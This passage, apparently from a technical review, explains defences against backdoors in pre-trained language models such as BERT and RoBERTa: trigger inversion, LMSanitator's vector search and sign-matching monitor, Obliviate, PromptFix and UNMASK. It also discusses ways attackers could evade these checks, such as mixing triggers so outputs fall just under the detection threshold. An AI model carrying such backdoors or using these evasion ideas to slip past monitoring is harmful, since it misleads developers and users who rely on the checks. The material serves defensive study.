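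Defenders usually search a model for a backdoor by trigger inversion. They look for a short addition to the input that makes a classifier give every text the same label, and treat the model as backdoored if they find one. The technique is mature for images, where the search can follow the gradient and change each pixel a little at a time. Words can't be changed in small steps, because no word lies halfway between "cf" and "film". Defenders can adjust input vectors instead, but Wei and colleagues point out that this search often fails to converge or ends on vectors that match no real word.

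Backdoors in a pre-trained model add a second problem. The model has no classes yet, so the defender has no label to target, and the search would have to consider every word the model might predict at [MASK]. Mei and colleagues expect trigger inversion to fail against NOTABLE for this reason, and suggest that narrowing the possible outputs might help.

Mei and colleagues tested an existing detector, T-Miner, which trains a second network to rewrite texts until the classifier changes its answer. They gave it nine models with the NOTABLE backdoor and nine without. T-Miner found one of the nine backdoored models and called the other 17 models clean, for an accuracy of 55.6%, compared with 50% for calling every model clean. They suspect that T-Miner did poorly because its network, an older type called an LSTM, is too different from models like BERT. The result is therefore only weak evidence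 about NOTABLE itself, especially since T-Miner's accuracy on large models of BERT's type was already below 60% in earlier tests.

PICCOLO, a stronger method, replaces the table of input vectors with a calculation that accepts a probability for each word, so the search can move gradually from one word to another. Wei and colleagues tested it on POR, the attack that fixes the [CLS] vector. They planted six triggers in each of twelve models, added a news classifier, and ran 20 searches per model. PICCOLO converged in only 8 of the 240 searches, each time on words that happened to mislead the classifier rather than on a planted trigger. When they plotted the loss around a correct trigger, they saw a narrow dip surrounded by peaks, so a search will rarely reach it. They had to leave out a PICCOLO step that assumes the backdoor is in the classification layer, and they didn't try PICCOLO on BToP.

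### Searching for the planted vector

LMSanitator, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, looks for the attacker's output vector and ignores the trigger words. It relies on two effects of attacks like BToP. A trigger moves the output far from its normal position, and it gives very different sentences nearly the same output. The defender needs about 2,000 ordinary sentences without labels, and proceeds as follows:

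1. Insert seven trainable vectors at a random point in each sentence. Run the sentence through the model with these vectors and through a copy of the model without them.
2. Adjust the inserted vectors so that the two outputs move apart while the outputs for different sentences become alike.
3. If the search converges, record the output as a candidate. Then start again from different vectors, with a penalty for returning to a candidate already found.
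4. Discard candidates that probably don't come from a backdoor.

For BToP the output in question is the mask vector. Leaving out the penalty, the search minimises

L = −MSE(h', h) − H

where h' is the output with the inserted vectors and h is the output without them. H measures how alike the outputs in a batch are. It is the entropy of each entry's values across the batch, which is highest when all the sentences have the same value. With 32 sentences, the maximum is ln 32, or 3.466.

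The last step requires H to be at least 3.446, so the outputs must be almost identical. This matters because inserted vectors can also push a clean model's outputs far from normal, but those outputs are scattered. The defender also discards a candidate if its inserted vectors contain numbers outside the range in the model's input table, since no real word could have produced them.

As defined, the penalty in step 3 pushes the output away from whichever earlier candidate is farthest from it, which wouldn't stop the search from returning to a nearer one. Yet the penalty clearly helped in practice. On BERT-base, the search found three different planted vectors in 53 restarts with the penalty, but only two in 1,000 restarts without it. The code may therefore use the nearest candidate instead.

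Many restarts are necessary because most attempts fail. When RoBERTa-large contained a single planted vector, about one attempt in 20 succeeded. At that rate, 30 restarts would find the vector 79% of the time. Planting six vectors, as BToP does, gives the defender more chances to find one.

### How well the search detects backdoors

Wei and colleagues ran 30 restarts on each of 960 models, half of them clean, and called a model backdoored if any candidate survived. LMSanitator classified 92.8% of the models correctly. The table compares its results for backdoors planted at [MASK] by BToP with those for backdoors planted at [CLS] by NeuBA and POR.

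| Model | [MASK]: accuracy | Backdoors missed | Clean models flagged | [CLS]: accuracy | Backdoors missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 96.7% | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 83.3% | 13 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| RoBERTa-base | 95.0% | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 92.5% | 0 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| BERT-large | 100% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 89.2% | 5 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| BERT-base | 100% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 98.3% | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

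LMSanitator missed only one of 120 BToP models. It missed 20 backdoors at [CLS], but 18 of those were planted by NeuBA and only two by POR, so these figures don't show that backdoors at [MASK] are easier to find in general. Wei and colleagues also chose the search settings for each type of model using five extra models they had poisoned with BToP, which probably favoured BToP in the comparison.

False alarms matter more in practice than they appear to in the table. LMSanitator flagged 4 of the 120 clean models in the [MASK] test, or 3.3%. If one model in a thousand on a public hub had a BToP backdoor, a developer who scanned them all would flag about 33 clean models for every backdoored one. A warning would still be a good reason to choose another model, since scanning another one takes only about 6 minutes for RoBERTa-base and 16 for RoBERTa-large on a consumer graphics card.

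A developer who wants to keep a flagged model has to find all the planted vectors, which takes longer. With 1,000 restarts, LMSanitator recovered 239 of the 252 vectors planted in 42 models, or 94.8%. This total covers BToP and three other attacks. The search took almost 4 hours for RoBERTa-base and 11 for RoBERTa-large. LMSanitator also found 11 of the 12 vectors in two poisoned models that the NeuBA team had published on Hugging Face.

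The search sometimes returned vectors that nobody had planted. Wei and colleagues found that these were mixtures of two planted vectors, and that inserting two triggers together produced a mixture like this.

### Checking live texts against the recovered vectors

To use a poisoned model safely, the developer compares the model's output for each text with the recovered vectors. LMSanitator compares only the signs of the entries and treats the text as triggered if more than 80% match those of a recovered vector. For RoBERTa-large, that means at least 820 of 1,024 entries.

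If the signs of a clean text were random, about 512 would match, and Wei and colleagues calculate the chance of a false alarm as 2.6 × 10⁻⁸⁸. They assume that the entries are independent, which is unrealistic for a language model. In a more pessimistic calculation, where each sign matches with a probability of 75%, the chance is 0.007%. In the four cases they examined in detail, the monitor flagged no clean texts.

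When LMSanitator flags a text, it deletes one word at a time, then two neighbouring words, and so on, until the output no longer matches. It then classifies what remains. The sign check itself adds between 7% and 20% to the running time.

Wei and colleagues tested this on frozen models adapted with P-tuning, where BToP's success rate without a defence was usually close to 100%. With LMSanitator, it fell below 1% in 22 of 24 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on Enron spam, where the rate was 1.28% for BERT-large and 26.69% for RoBERTa-large. On RTE with RoBERTa-base, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time with LMSanitator and 35.7% with ONION, and LMSanitator reduced clean accuracy slightly less than ONION did.

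The 26.69% on Enron is about a third of the undefended rate, which was the lowest for BToP. A likely explanation is that the trigger moved the mask vector only part of the way to its target in these long emails. This partial shift can change the label even when fewer than 80% of the signs match.

The defence was less effective against attacks on [CLS]. The attack success rate was still at least 1% in 30 of the 48 combinations with NeuBA and POR, and the highest was 37.13%.

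Wei and colleagues also ran these tests as if the search were perfect, adding by hand any planted vectors that LMSanitator had missed. They argue that the attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had found, but an attacker who can query the classifier could find out by trying each trigger. If the search misses each vector independently 5.2% of the time, about 27% of models with six triggers would have at least one that the monitor doesn't recognise.

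Combining triggers might also help the attacker. Adding the patterns ++−− and +−+− gives (2, 0, 0, −2), which has the same signs as both originals in half of the entries and no clear sign in the other half. The output would match each planted vector in about 75% of the entries, just below the threshold, so the monitor would have to check for the mixture as well. Even if it did, deleting a run of neighbouring words couldn't remove two different triggers at opposite ends of a long review. Wei and colleagues did test several attacks designed to escape the search, and the ones that escaped most often generally lost much of their effectiveness.

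No test covers NOTABLE, which doesn't hold the mask vector constant. If the vectors vary from text to text, LMSanitator could discard them as too dissimilar.

### Monitoring after full fine-tuning

The sign check relies on the model staying frozen, but prompt-based fine-tuning changes all the weights. The developer can still search for planted vectors before fine-tuning, but the mask vector that a trigger produces afterwards may no longer match the one the search recovered.

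The signs of the output's entries are fairly resistant to change. Suppose a triggered text originally gives exactly the BToP target, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and fine-tuning shifts each entry by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then 98% of the signs still match when s is 0.5, 84% when it is 1 and 75% when it is 1.5. The match falls to 80% at about s = 1.19, when the vector has moved a distance of 38, more than its original length of 32. Real outputs don't reproduce the target exactly, and entries that start closer to zero would change sign sooner.

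With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning changes the weights very little, so the check would probably still work. It might not work with more data, since conventional fine-tuning on 6,000 examples moved POR's triggered outputs far from the planted vector. The check could also miss a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, because a trigger only has to keep the mask vector on the wrong side of the boundary between two label words.

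The developer can avoid this problem simply by keeping a copy of the downloaded model, passing each text through it first, and comparing that output with the recovered vectors. The copy still has the original backdoor, so fine-tuning the classifier doesn't affect the check. Wei and colleagues describe this arrangement for frozen models and reject it only because every text has to go through a model twice, which roughly doubled the running time. The extra time may be acceptable for a fully fine-tuned classifier.

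### Obliviate

Other defences try to make the classifier ignore the trigger. Obliviate, by Kim and colleagues, is for developers who freeze the model and train small added layers. It adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_task − λ₁ · (size of the added weights) + λ₂ · (size of the attention scores)

The first new term increases the L2 norm of the added weights. These weights are learned from clean data, and the aim is for them to outweigh the poisoned ones. The second term lowers the L2 norm of the attention scores, which discourages the model from concentrating on a few tokens. Because the scores add up to one, their norm is lowest when the model spreads its attention evenly. The norm is 0.32 if [CLS] gives ten tokens 10% of its attention each, but 0.91 if it gives a trigger 91% and the other nine tokens 1% each.

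Obliviate needs only the developer's own labelled data. Kim and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-base against POR, NeuBA and BadPre, with three kinds of added layers and three datasets. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded nearly every time in most of these combinations. Obliviate reduced the success rate to between 0.2% and 9.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.78 points. On SST-2, it lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on untampered models by 0.1 to 1.3 points, so developers could use it as a precaution.

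They also tried RECIPE, which cleans the pre-trained model itself. Against POR on SST-2, it left attack success rates of 13% to 32% and reduced clean accuracy more than Obliviate did.

None of the attacks in Kim and colleagues' main experiments fixes the mask vector, although BadPre does poison the predictions at [MASK]. The developer could easily adapt the attention term to a prompt-based classifier by applying it to the attention from [MASK] to other tokens, but the term for added weights has no direct equivalent when the whole model is fine-tuned. Kim and colleagues chose the largest λ values that lowered accuracy on a validation set by no more than 2%. This rule is hard to apply in few-shot learning, because with 32 validation examples a single additional error lowers accuracy by 3.1 points.

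### Counteracting prompts and suspicious tokens

*PromptFix* (2024) is designed for few-shot learning and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains two sets of prompt vectors against each other, one to imitate a trigger by causing wrong predictions and the other to restore the correct ones. The developer keeps the second set in the classifier's input. Because the vectors imitating the trigger don't have to correspond to actual words, the method can work without identifying the attacker's words.

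This approach suits prompt-based classifiers, and it runs its search on the finished classifier, so the developer knows which labels to test. BToP would still be a difficult case, because prompt vectors that counteract one of its six triggers may not work against another.

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) addresses a different case, where the developer's training data is poisoned. During training, it detects tokens whose input vectors change unusually, then neutralises those vectors. It needs no separate clean model, but it needs poisoned examples to reveal the trigger.

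A developer who downloads a BToP or NOTABLE model normally has clean data, so training on it wouldn't reveal that "cf" is the trigger. Inspecting the published input table may not reveal it either, because NOTABLE doesn't need to change the table. Once the developer has identified the trigger, which is the harder step, replacing its vector with a neutral one should disable it, even though the response is stored in later layers.

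### Removal from masked diffusion models

Once a defender knows the trigger, removal can be straightforward, as Wang and colleagues show for masked diffusion models. Their method, UNMASK, first looks for the trigger by hiding each token of a prompt in turn and giving it a score:

score = influence × m / (m + c)

The influence is the resulting change in the predicted answer, averaged over the five positions that change most. The other factor measures how badly the token fits its context. The model gives the token probability c when the rest of the prompt is visible and m when the whole prompt is hidden. For an ordinary word with c = 0.2 and m = 0.001, the factor is 0.005. For a trigger with c = 0.00001 and the same m, it is 0.99.

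The test needs to measure both how strongly a word influences the answer and how badly it fits its context. An important word in a clean prompt also strongly influences the answer, and a rare name may fit its context badly without affecting the answer much. In one setting, influence alone was no better than chance at separating triggered prompts from clean ones.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 models backdoored with ShadowMask or BadDLM. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, it detected an average of 99.3% of triggered ones, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven adapted methods. It correctly located the trigger in over 99% of cases on average.

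To remove the backdoor, they use a frozen copy of the poisoned model as a teacher. The copy behaves normally as long as it sees no trigger, so the defender doesn't need a clean model. The student starts as the same poisoned model and learns to minimise

L = Σ_j D(T_j(x) ‖ S_j(x + trigger)) + Σ_j D(T_j(x) ‖ S_j(x))

Here x is a clean prompt, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and T_j and S_j are the teacher's and student's predictions at position j of the answer. The first sum trains the student to answer as if the trigger weren't there. The second keeps the student's answers to clean prompts the same. The 512 training prompts needed no answers, and the 600 training steps changed only a small set of added weights.

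The attack success rate fell to zero for ShadowMask on all four types of model, and averaged 1% over both attacks. Removal was least complete for a BadDLM backdoor that bypasses the model's safety training, where 4% to 5% of attacks still worked. Another language model rated the answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average rating fell only from 3.57 to 3.56. The largest drop was from 3.76 to 3.38, on a Dream-7B model with a backdoor that inserts content into answers.

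An attacker could try to evade UNMASK by training the trigger to have less influence on the first prediction. In the one configuration that Wang and colleagues tested, this lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%.

UNMASK finds triggers in prompts, so the defender can repair the model only after someone submits a prompt containing a trigger. LMSanitator can detect a backdoor before that happens. The two methods could complement each other on BERT and RoBERTa, which also predict hidden words. A developer could compute UNMASK's scores from the predictions at [MASK] and use the same kind of training to stop an identified trigger from changing the mask vector. With BToP, the developer would have to identify and remove up to six triggers. Wang and colleagues tested only models that generate text, so it is unknown how well this would work for classifiers.
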